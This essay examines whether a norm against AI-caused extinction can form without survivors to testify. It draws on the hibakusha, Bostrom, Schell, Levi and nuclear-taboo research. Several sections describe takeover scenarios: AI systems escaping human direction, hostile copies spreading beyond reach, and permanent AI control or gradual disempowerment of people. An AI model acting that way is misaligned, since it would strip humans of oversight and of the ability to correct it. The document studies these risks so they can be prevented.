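# Extinction-Level AI Risk and the Absence of Survivors to Testify

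## What atomic bomb survivors contributed, and why AI extinction would leave no equivalent

Extinction-level AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill everyone on Earth or permanently take control of human affairs away from humans. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spent decades telling the world what the bombs had done to them, and many people credit their testimony with helping to keep nuclear weapons out of war since 1945. People who worry about AI risk often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but the comparison is limited because human extinction would leave nobody to give or hear such testimony. If societies come to forbid terrible things mainly by living through them once, a prohibition on AI that could end humanity would have to arise some other way.

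### The hibakusha and how they came to testify

Hibakusha, literally "person affected by the bomb" (Taipei Times, 2020), is the Japanese word for survivors of the two atomic bombings. Tanaka, in his *Nobel Prize lecture* (2024), put the number who survived exposure to the bombs at 400,000, while Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nihon Hidankyo* gives 650,000. The larger figure matches the number of people the Japanese government has recognised as hibakusha, under a law that also covers those who entered the cities in the following two weeks and children still in the womb. About 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki had died by the end of 1945, according to the estimates Tanaka used.

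For most of the first decade after the bombings, very few survivors spoke in public. *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Shimotaka and Mizukawa, 2025) traces the silence to September 1945, when the American-led occupation authorities issued a press code restricting news about the bombings. After the occupation ended in 1952, the Japanese government still gave survivors no assistance, and many lived with illness and their neighbours' prejudice.

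This changed after 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and radioactive fallout came down on Japanese fishing boats. All 23 crew members of one boat, the Lucky Dragon, developed acute radiation sickness. One died, according to the University of Sheffield's *A Nobel Peace Prize for survivors of the atomic bombings*, which also credits the incident with prompting many hibakusha to speak. More than 30 million people in Japan signed a petition against nuclear weapons and tests. In August 1955 campaigners held the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs in Hiroshima. At the second conference, in Nagasaki a year later, survivors founded a national confederation, Nihon Hidankyo. Survivors travelled to Western countries in the 1960s, and nearly 40 Nihon Hidankyo representatives took part in the United Nations special sessions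 on disarmament of 1978 and 1982. From 1983 a foundation tied to Hiroshima's city government had survivors speak to pupils on school trips.

Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024) gave as a reason that its members had demonstrated "through witness testimony that nuclear weapons must never be used again". The committee credited the hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings, with contributing greatly to what it called the nuclear taboo, a norm that makes using these weapons morally unacceptable. A norm is a shared expectation about what states, companies or people may not do, whether or not it is written into law. States can follow a norm without supporting a law that matches it. No nuclear-armed state attended the March 2025 meeting of parties to the 2017 treaty prohibiting the use and possession of nuclear weapons, yet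 those states have kept to the practice of non-use for some eight decades. How much of that restraint testimony caused is disputed, and a prize announcement is a tribute, not a historical investigation.

The witnesses are now dying. Japan's welfare ministry counted 91,105 living hibakusha at the end of March 2026, with an average age of 86.66, according to Jiji Press' *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. That was 8,025 fewer than a year earlier and about a quarter of the peak of 372,264 that the government recorded in fiscal 1980. The Japan Times, in an article on Hiroshima's efforts to preserve testimony, counted only 29 survivors willing and able to speak publicly in April 2025. Adnkronos' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads* reports that Nihon Hidankyo plans to decide by next year's general meeting whether to continue under the survivors' children and other supporters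 or to dissolve.

### Five things that survivors and an aftermath supply

Having survivors of the atomic bombings led to at least five things that the word "testimony" lumps together: proof that the harm is real, a vivid picture of it, a speaker with moral authority, public knowledge that everyone shares, and time and power to act. These can occur separately, so a proposed substitute for survivors may supply one and lack the rest.

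The survivors' most basic contribution was proof. Anyone who visited Hiroshima could see that a single bomb had destroyed a city, but the slower effects of radiation took decades to establish, and researchers could do so only by following people who had lived. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF) in Hiroshima has studied mortality among survivors since 1950. It has found raised risks of leukaemia and of cancers of the stomach, lung and liver, as well as effects on stroke and heart disease. Its next report is due to extend the follow-up by 18 years, to 2021, which will more than double the number of recorded deaths among people who were under 30 when exposed.

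Survivors' accounts also give people a picture of what happened, which figures like these do not. Tanaka was 13 and at home, about three kilometres from the centre of the Nagasaki explosion. In Oslo he described walking with his mother over a mountain pass three days later and seeing blackened ruins all the way to the port. He found one aunt's charred body in the remains of her house. Another aunt had died of her burns just before he arrived, and the family cremated her themselves. He recalled that he felt almost no emotion and simply kept walking. Such detail helps people "describe the indescribable", in the words of the Norwegian Nobel Committee. It does not in itself serve as proof, because a novelist or film-maker can vividly depict something that has never happened.

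A novelist cannot write with the authority of someone who was there. Listeners may reject a survivor's politics, but they can hardly accuse him of speculating about whether the bomb burns people. This authority is hard to pass on, even to survivors' own children. One of them, quoted in Adnkronos' *2,000 Children of A-Bomb Survivors Support Hidankyo Movement*, admitted to having no comparable experience and added, "I can't talk clearly about such things." Since 2012, Hiroshima has tried to address this by training "memory keepers", volunteers and others who learn the testimony of hibakusha and deliver it on their behalf. The Japan Times put their number at about 240. They can convey the overall picture and much of the detail, but their authority comes from the survivors they speak for.

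A fact becomes common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. This matters most between rivals, since a government that dreads nuclear war is little reassured unless it believes that the other side dreads it too. *AI Hiroshima*, an online forum post about whether a vivid example of destruction can forestall a larger one, says that nobody doubted what the weapons could do when the Cold War began. That is right about the blast, but for seven years censorship held back much of what the survivors knew. Their later campaigns helped to close the gap. When hibakusha spoke in the General Assembly Hall and mounted exhibitions in its lobby, diplomats from opposing states took in the same account together. A petition with 30 million names likewise showed each signatory how many others had signed.

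The last contribution is time and power to act, and it comes from the aftermath more than from any individual witness. An aftermath here means the period after a harm in which people are alive, free and powerful enough to learn from it and change course. Tanaka's lecture largely chronicles one such period. Twelve years passed between the bombings and Japan's first law on medical care for survivors, and almost 72 before 122 countries voted for the treaty of 2017. In between, survivors lobbied ministries, went to court on behalf of hibakusha living abroad and surveyed their own members. The occupation years show why the definition includes freedom. Hibakusha were alive then and had as much to tell as they ever would, but they had little chance to say it and even less to act on it, so for most practical purposes their aftermath began late.

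### The argument in premises

Two kinds of outcome would leave nothing of this sort. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined the corresponding risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Irreversible loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human direction and people can no longer regain it, even if they are alive. Bostrom had a broader category into which such a state could fall. He called it a "crunch": human life goes on in some form, but what humanity might have become is out of reach for good. (He measured that potential by the prospect of technologically enhanced successors to present-day humans, a standard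 that one need not share to see the loss.)

With these terms, the argument about survivors runs as follows:

1. The worst AI outcomes, extinction and irreversible loss of control, leave no witness and no aftermath.
2. Strong norms of restraint have depended on witnesses or on an aftermath.
3. So a norm against these outcomes must rest on something else, or it will not form in time.

A witness here means someone who has lived through the harm and can tell people who are still able to act on what they hear. Extinction by definition leaves no witnesses. After an irreversible loss of control, people might remember how it happened and explain it to one another, but their listeners would be unable to act on it. They would be in a position like that of the hibakusha under the press code, except that the occupation ended in 1952 and the loss of control would be permanent. The first premise therefore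 holds for extinction, but for loss of control it depends on the loss being as complete and permanent as the definition requires.

The second premise is a historical claim that could be false. A single strong norm that formed before anyone had suffered the harm would show that witnesses are not strictly necessary, although it would not show that such norms are easy to establish. The conclusion does not predict extinction, and it leaves open that some other foundation might be enough. Its final words, "in time", are important because a norm has to be in force before the point of no return, after which a catastrophe can no longer be prevented, and that point may pass before anyone has been harmed.

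The reasoning behind the first premise comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. He observed that people learned to handle car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl by going through them many times, seeing what happened, limiting the damage and adjusting. With an existential risk, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," because the first error is final. In one of his examples, someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. That person cannot rewrite the instruction and try again, as an engineer could after a program crashed.

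Bostrom drew a second consequence that is closer to the subject of norms. Institutions and moral norms that grew out of experience with other dangers may not work for this one, and people might struggle to take it seriously "simply because we have never yet witnessed such disasters". This does not establish the second premise. People learn by trial and error which precautions work, whereas the claim about norms concerns how they come to feel bound by a prohibition. A society might have excellent information about a danger and still never treat the dangerous act as forbidden, so someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about learning and still doubt that prohibitions need victims.

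Bostrom thought that people have some guidance even without a precedent. He noted that fiction, such as the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, helps people imagine extinction to some extent, and that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. But for most serious existential risks, he added, no milder version has occurred. He recommended foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before any disaster has shown the need for it. The same paper contains a reason to doubt that foresight is enough, because people predicted the US-Soviet nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

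People who warn of extinction also cannot build a record of being right, as a dam inspector can. If the inspector's warning is ignored and the dam bursts, people will listen to the inspector about the next one. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* touches on this problem in comparing the AI debate of September 2026 with the nuclear debate of 1945. Within days of Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, wrote that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. The article remarks that if it did, there would probably be nobody around to confirm that she had been right.

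### Cooper's warning about an AI Hiroshima

Yvette Cooper brought the comparison with Hiroshima into British foreign policy in July 2026, when she was foreign secretary. Her essay for the magazine of the London think tank Chatham House, *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), listed AI among the forces making the world more dangerous. Bicer (2026), in *UK's top diplomat warns of 'AI Hiroshima' and shifting world order*, quotes its best-known line: "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." Two weeks later, a new prime minister moved Cooper to the health department, according to The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026).

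Cooper wrote that governments agreed on rules for nuclear technology only after they had seen what it did to Hiroshima and had asked themselves what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands. The great powers have no comparable principles for AI, and she wanted Britain to use its influence to bring them together on safety before a disaster. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* reports that she urged the United States and China in particular to reach a consensus, and that she expected AI to become the dominant issue in foreign policy within two years.

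Her account of the past is close to the second premise, and it creates a difficulty for her proposal. If governments agreed on nuclear technology only after Hiroshima, a government that wants agreement on AI without a comparable disaster needs something else to persuade the others. Urging them not to wait tells them what is at stake, but it does not give them the proof or the shared public knowledge that, by her account, moved them last time.

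Cooper was also warning about harms that, unlike extinction, leave survivors. *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (The National, 2026) reports that she named autonomous weapons, chatbots that draw people into extremism, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In an interview, she spoke of hostile actors, including state-backed criminals and terrorist groups, who turn technology against others. Even after an AI Hiroshima, some survivors would describe what had happened, and governments would still be there to respond. Waiting for such an event would be a grave mistake, but governments could do so and might even get their agreement afterwards. Cooper's argument is about the harm of learning too late, whereas after extinction no one would be left to learn.

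Nihon Hidankyo's members survived two atomic bombings, but they also speak about global nuclear war, which nobody has experienced. In Oslo, Tanaka asked his listeners to imagine damage hundreds or thousands of times greater, from some 4,000 warheads ready for launch. They could follow him because a nuclear war would involve the same kind of weapon, in greater numbers and with greater power. Survivors of an AI Hiroshima could speak about extinction with similar force only if the smaller disaster had come about in much the same way as the larger one would. A terrorist group's use of an AI system, the sort of case Cooper had in mind, would teach people a great deal about terrorists with AI but much less about AI systems that no human directs.

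## Which AI outcomes would leave no one able to testify or act

Extinction and irreversible loss of control are quite different outcomes, and either could happen quickly or slowly, but the argument's first premise treats both as leaving no witness and no aftermath. The table shows, for each of five outcomes, whether anyone could describe the harm from experience, whether other people could hear them, and whether those listeners could still change what happens next.

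| Outcome | Is there a witness? | Can anyone hear? | Can the hearers still change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | No | No | No |
| Extinction over years | Yes, until the last people die | Yes, until the last people die | Only before the point of no return |
| Survivors under permanent AI control | Yes | Perhaps, if people remain free to talk | No |
| Slow loss of human influence with no single event | Yes, but people may not know what they are witnessing | Yes, though AI systems may filter much of what they hear | Yes at first, then less and less, and in the end no |
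| A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves institutions standing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Extinction, fast and slow

If everyone died within hours or days, nobody would have time to learn anything from the first deaths. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the writer Jonathan Schell thought that this suddenness set nuclear war apart from other threats to the environment. People can watch pollution build up and decide to stop it, but they would have no such chance in a full-scale nuclear war. An AI catastrophe that unfolded as fast would also leave people no time to observe the harm and stop it.

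Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the planet and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill those who survived the initial disaster. The premise that extinction leaves no witnesses needs no such explanation, because it is true by definition, whether extinction is likely or next to impossible.

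Extinction could also take years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He thought the handover would most probably happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. In his account, automated industries become able to sustain an economy without humans, and people then die from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. The dates and percentage are one researcher's judgement, but the order of events matters here because, for several years, there would be people who had watched others die and could describe it to large audiences. If the process were still reversible, they could also act on the early deaths, as people do after other disasters. Once the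 last person had died, no one would be left to testify or act, just as in a sudden extinction.

### Survivors under AI control

If AI systems instead took control permanently but left people alive, billions of people might be able to testify to what had happened but have no later chance to act on it.

A tyranny that relied on AI might not end as earlier ones have. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse orders or join an uprising. A state that automated its police and army would no longer depend on their consent. With good enough AI, it might also predict unrest and stop it before it grew. Workers could not gain anything by striking in an economy that had no use for human labour. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues write, people might live like cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for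 food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence.

Permanent loss of control is still a strong claim and needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failing to regain control by some date does not make the loss permanent. Someone who says it is permanent has to show why people have no realistic way to regain control. The survivors probably could not show this, so they would have a reason to keep telling one another what had happened, in case the loss proved temporary.

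### Losing influence without an event

Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work people do to keep them running. They argue that these systems now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. Wages then make up less of the economy, and what people want to buy has less effect on what it produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to look after their citizens, much as some oil-rich states have had little need to answer to theirs. People might try to protect themselves by law, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth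 on changing the law and public opinion.

This can happen simply because companies, governments and consumers each follow their own incentives, even if no AI system plots against anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to testify about than Hiroshima, whose survivors could name the day and the place. A person living through it would have no date to give, and an honest description of their daily life might even be cheerful. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic power shrinks. In their simplified model, wages rise for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.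 Workers who testified during the rise would truthfully report that things were going well. The harm may also be one that people cannot "recognize in advance", and by then many of them might be getting their news and analysis from AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the process by tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They concede that measurement is difficult, partly because there is often no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. Such statistics might provide proof, but they could not provide the vivid picture or moral authority that the hibakusha did.

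In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without reflecting on it or fighting over it. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they believe is happening. For example, customers who think a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off major social conflict before such AI exists.

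Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answered "not necessarily", because pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in others. So the disagreement is mostly about whether resistance would be early and strong enough, and neither side can point to a past case of AI disempowering a society. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he treats as aids to thought rather than precedents that AI must follow. He also notes that even prominent AI experts range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, which gives some support to both sides. People would probably notice large changes, and many would protest, but they might never agree on what they were seeing. Even if everyone were a witness, they could fail to produce the shared public knowledge that a norm needs.

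### A disaster that leaves institutions standing

A disaster that killed a large share of humanity could still leave in place everything that testimony requires, though it would be far more horrible to live through than years of rising wages. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even the deaths of billions would not be extinction if other people survived. They add that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. If courts, parliaments and newspapers still worked, survivors could give evidence within months, and governments could act on it.

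If institutions collapsed as well, the survivors would have just as much to tell, but they might need generations to regain the ability to act on it. A collapse from which humanity could never recover would be an existential catastrophe even though it left witnesses. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether people could testify and act after a disaster. People may be less able to change course after slowly losing influence, even if nobody dies, than after a war that kills millions.

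### The point of no return

The outcome of a catastrophe can be decided while everyone is still alive to talk about it. Schell illustrated this with two imaginary disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and may one day repopulate it. In the second, someone releases a substance that sterilises every human being and does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," Schell wrote, but the species would die out. People could accurately describe what had happened for decades afterwards, but their accounts could not save the species unless someone found a way to restore fertility.

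Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, because whether the first leads to the second depends on biology and on what technology people still have. The point of no return also depends on what people can still do, so it need not come when the damage is greatest, or even when it is visible. With AI, it might come when copies of a hostile system were running in more places than anyone could find, or when food supplies, hospitals and armies depended so heavily on AI systems that switching them off would itself be a catastrophe. Either could happen before anyone had been hurt. Bostrom's 2002 paper, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, allows for an even longer delay, since a slow decline may take a long time to play out while near-term choices decide whether it becomes inevitable.

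Nobody could know that humanity had passed this point, because they would have to know that every possible attempt to recover would fail, including attempts that nobody had made. People may therefore think they have years left when they have none, or give up while they could still succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the second mistake, writing that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds among the open research questions, and they believe that people can still intervene against gradual disempowerment.

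For testimony to help, the harm that convinces people has to come before the point of no return, and early enough to leave time to act. The hibakusha had that time, since humanity was still there after their decades of campaigning. Where AI is concerned, the interval might be much shorter, or the order might be reversed, so that the first harm anyone noticed came after the last chance to prevent the rest. (A smaller disaster might come first and give people longer.)

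### Levi, Schell and speaking for the dead

Extinction may be less different from Hiroshima than it seems. The people who suffered most there were directly under the explosion, and they died without testifying. Tanaka, who spoke for the survivors in Oslo, was some way off when the bomb fell on Nagasaki. If people like him could speak for the dead, perhaps extinction is only a more extreme case of what has always been true of testimony, that the dead cannot give it themselves.

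Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, wrote in *The Drowned and the Saved*, published in Italian in 1986, "We, the survivors, are not the true witnesses." In *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament*, the critic Clive James explains that the typical prisoner did not get out alive, and that a prisoner needed more than luck to survive. Levi's training as a chemist got him into a special camp for useful workers. "Those at the heart of the story had no story," James adds. On this view, survivors are an unrepresentative sample, and what made them unrepresentative is closely connected with why they lived.

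According to The Conversation's *70 years on, Primo Levi's If This Is a Man*, Levi thought the lack of a complete witness made survivors' testimony more urgent, since only those who had escaped the fate of the dead could bear witness for them. If he was right, no mass killing has ever had a complete witness, so this lack cannot be what sets extinction apart. Levi could speak for the drowned, as he called those who died in the camps, because he had been close enough to see what happened to them and people outside the camps could read his account. Extinction would leave no nearby survivors and no readers.

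Schell called the testimony of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors a vivid record, but thought it covered only a tiny corner of what a full nuclear war would be like and nothing of extinction. He noticed that as an imagined nuclear attack gets bigger, there is at first a great deal to say about injuries, hunger and the breakdown of society. Beyond a certain size there is less and less to say, because fewer people are left to go through it. When no one is left, there is no human experience to describe. "No one has ever seen extinction and no one ever will," he wrote. Picturing a visitor from another planet walking through the ruins does not help, because whoever does so has "covertly manufactured a survivor".

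Schell also thought that extinction involves a loss to which nobody could testify. Besides killing everyone alive, it would prevent all future generations from being born. A survivor can describe what was done to a neighbour, but nobody can have known people who never existed or seen them suffer. He concluded that ordinary sympathy, which extends to living beings, is the wrong response to this part of the loss, and he suspected that this was one reason people found it so hard to care.

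Elsewhere in the book, however, Schell makes the gap look smaller. He describes genocide as an extinction within mankind and the closest thing to a precursor in history. When killers destroy a whole community, they also destroy most of those who would mourn the victims, punish the killers or remember what happened. Levi's books are testimony about such an attempt. These first-hand accounts of something resembling extinction exist because the attempt did not fully succeed and the rest of the world was still there.

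For witnesses, then, extinction differs from Hiroshima only in degree until the last survivor dies. It differs in kind because it would leave no one to tell, whereas other people could speak about the dead of Hiroshima to a world that was able to respond. Schell concluded that people must respond to extinction before it happens or lose the chance. He added that the living do experience it in one sense, as a shadow over their lives. But people who dread extinction can speak only as people under threat, without a survivor's authority, because they have not been through it.

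### Whether most AI harm would be survivable

Critics may object that these outcomes are an unlikely extreme. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, makes a similar argument. It criticises comparisons between AI and the immediate effects of nuclear attack because it says they encourage the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. It recommends thinking of AI as a disruption of global systems, closer to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter. Its examples are disinformation that sows distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democracy. These harms leave people alive to testify about them, and societies can learn from them as they do from other harms.

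The argument about survivors concerns only the worst outcomes. Someone can accept that nearly all AI harm will be partial and survivable, and that governments should spend most of their effort on it, and still hold that extinction would leave no witnesses. The comparison with nuclear winter is also less reassuring than it may sound. Schell thought it exceedingly unlikely that the explosions and radiation of a nuclear war would kill everyone directly. He thought a war could end the species mainly through uncertain cascading effects, which might damage the natural world so badly that humans could no longer live in it. Kulveit and colleagues think that an accumulation of smaller changes could be equally final.

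If the argument is limited to the worst outcomes, however, examples of ordinary AI harm do little to support it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe needs separate evidence. Schell tried to avoid a similar problem with nuclear war by arguing that the stake in extinction is infinite, that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, and that people must therefore treat a possible extinction as certain. This argument is too strong, since it would require the same response to a one-in-a-billion chance as to an even one. Bostrom's more modest reason for giving extinction special weight is that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

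## Whether norms of restraint have needed victims

According to the second premise, strong norms require witnesses or an aftermath, and the comparison with Hiroshima also suggests that witnesses are effective in producing such norms. History gives reasons to doubt both claims. Scientists and diplomats have several times restrained a technology before it had hurt anyone, and governments failed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons even though two cities had been destroyed less than a year earlier.

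### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombings, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling nuclear weapons to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. He opened by telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which put the destruction of existing bombs first. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

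Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control of the atomic bomb to before Hiroshima. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns about the bomb to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, before anyone had built one. Proposals for international control became widespread only after August 1945. Scientists then formed groups to campaign for it, American officials considered making it policy, and in December Stalin agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. The destruction of two cities therefore probably helped turn a private worry into a serious diplomatic proposal, although the proposal failed.

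Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

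Hiroshima also pushed governments away from restraint. After the United States used the bomb, the Soviet Union sped up its bomb project and Britain restarted the one it had paused. The bombing showed that the weapon was terrible and that it worked, and a government could draw either lesson or both.

This was an imperfect test of testimony, since the occupation authorities were censoring the survivors at the time. But John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which follows six survivors through the bombing and its aftermath, filled an issue of The New Yorker in August 1946, during the negotiations. It also isn't clear how more testimony could have helped settle the main dispute, which was over who had to give up what first. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the result. The case still shows that vivid, undisputed proof of a harm can fail to produce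 an agreement.

### The nuclear taboo and the surveys

The norm that did emerge was narrower. Governments may keep nuclear weapons but should not use them in war.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case that this norm constrains governments in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions about nuclear use against Japan in 1945 with those in the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not easily explain American restraint in all these wars, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 and the United States had an enormous nuclear advantage during the Korean War. Tannenwald found that officials increasingly regarded nuclear use as illegitimate, whatever its military merits. Even officials who disliked the norm acknowledged it, as when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues in 1953 that the taboo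 on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Tannenwald partly credits the norm to the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, in which the hibakusha were prominent.

If Americans had absorbed a taboo on using nuclear weapons, they should reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than a conventional one. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied between groups of respondents. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear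 strike. That rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance was 70 per cent, and to about half when it was 45 per cent. Most people seemed to be weighing consequences, and many would drop their objection if a nuclear strike was useful enough.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave respondents a harder choice, similar to President Truman's in 1945. They read about a war that Iran had started by attacking an American aircraft carrier. The United States could either fight on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike to the ground war when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 per cent did when it would kill two million. In another version, about two-thirds preferred conventional bombing that would kill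 100,000 civilians to fighting on. The gap between two-thirds and 56 per cent suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such, but far too few to amount to a public taboo.

A defender of Tannenwald can reply that the public does not decide whether to launch. Her evidence concerns officials, who would have to live with the decision, whereas survey respondents give opinions about an imaginary war. Eight decades of non-use are also evidence of actual behaviour, which a survey cannot provide. But part of her explanation is that leaders feared public revulsion, and the surveys suggest that much of the public would approve of using nuclear weapons in a bad enough war.

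Neither side's evidence isolates the effect of testimony, but the surveys do show its limits. The respondents lived in a country where books, films and school lessons had told survivors' stories for decades, yet around half would accept killing civilians on the scale of Hiroshima or far beyond it. Where the norm has held, deterrence may have helped, as may the fact that a nuclear strike has rarely looked like the best military option.

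### Bodily harm and a short causal chain

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink examined international campaigns from the anti-slavery movement to late-twentieth-century environmentalism. They found that activists organised most effectively around the denial of legal equality of opportunity and, more relevant here, around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear causal chain assigned responsibility for the harm.

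A causal chain here is the story that links someone's decision to someone else's injury. The chain is very short for torture, because an identifiable person hurts a prisoner. Poverty involves a long chain of people and institutions, each of which can plausibly blame the next. Campaigners can sometimes shorten a chain by telling the story differently, as when activists against the marketing of baby formula in poor countries blamed infant deaths directly on the companies that sold it.

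Keck and Sikkink's finding is discouraging for a norm against AI that could cause extinction, because there are no injured people to point to and the chain from a company's decision to human extinction is long and disputed. But they were describing what makes success easier, and did not claim that a campaign must already have victims. In four other cases, people tried to restrain a technology before the harm they feared had occurred.

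### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

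Scientists appear to have respected the pause, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that the research should continue under stringent guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Their conclusions influenced the rules that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued the following year. Researchers had to match their precautions to the estimated risk, for instance by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared harms did not occur.

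Scientists acted together on a danger that had hurt nobody, but they gave up very little. A few hundred researchers postponed some experiments for about eight months, and since their competitors were waiting too, nobody fell far behind. In their letter, Berg and his colleagues specified exactly which experiments to put off. They were asking for time to think, and most participants at Asilomar wanted to get back to work.

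### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, several armed forces were working on lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. In October 1995, before any army had used such lasers on a large scale, states adopted a protocol banning them. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

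Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together military specialists, lawyers, eye doctors and experts on the psychology of blindness, and in 1993 it published their findings as *Blinding Weapons*. The doctors explained that a laser can destroy the retina instantly and that no treatment can repair it. Other experts described how people cope, or fail to cope, with suddenly losing their sight. This evidence helped answer the most awkward objection to a ban, that a blinded soldier is at least better off than a dead one.

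The Red Cross had no large group of laser victims to present, but in Keck and Sikkink's terms its campaign had everything else. People could understand the injury without meeting victims, because many knew someone who was blind and anyone could close their eyes to get some idea of it. The causal chain was also about as short as possible, since one soldier would aim the weapon and another would lose his sight.

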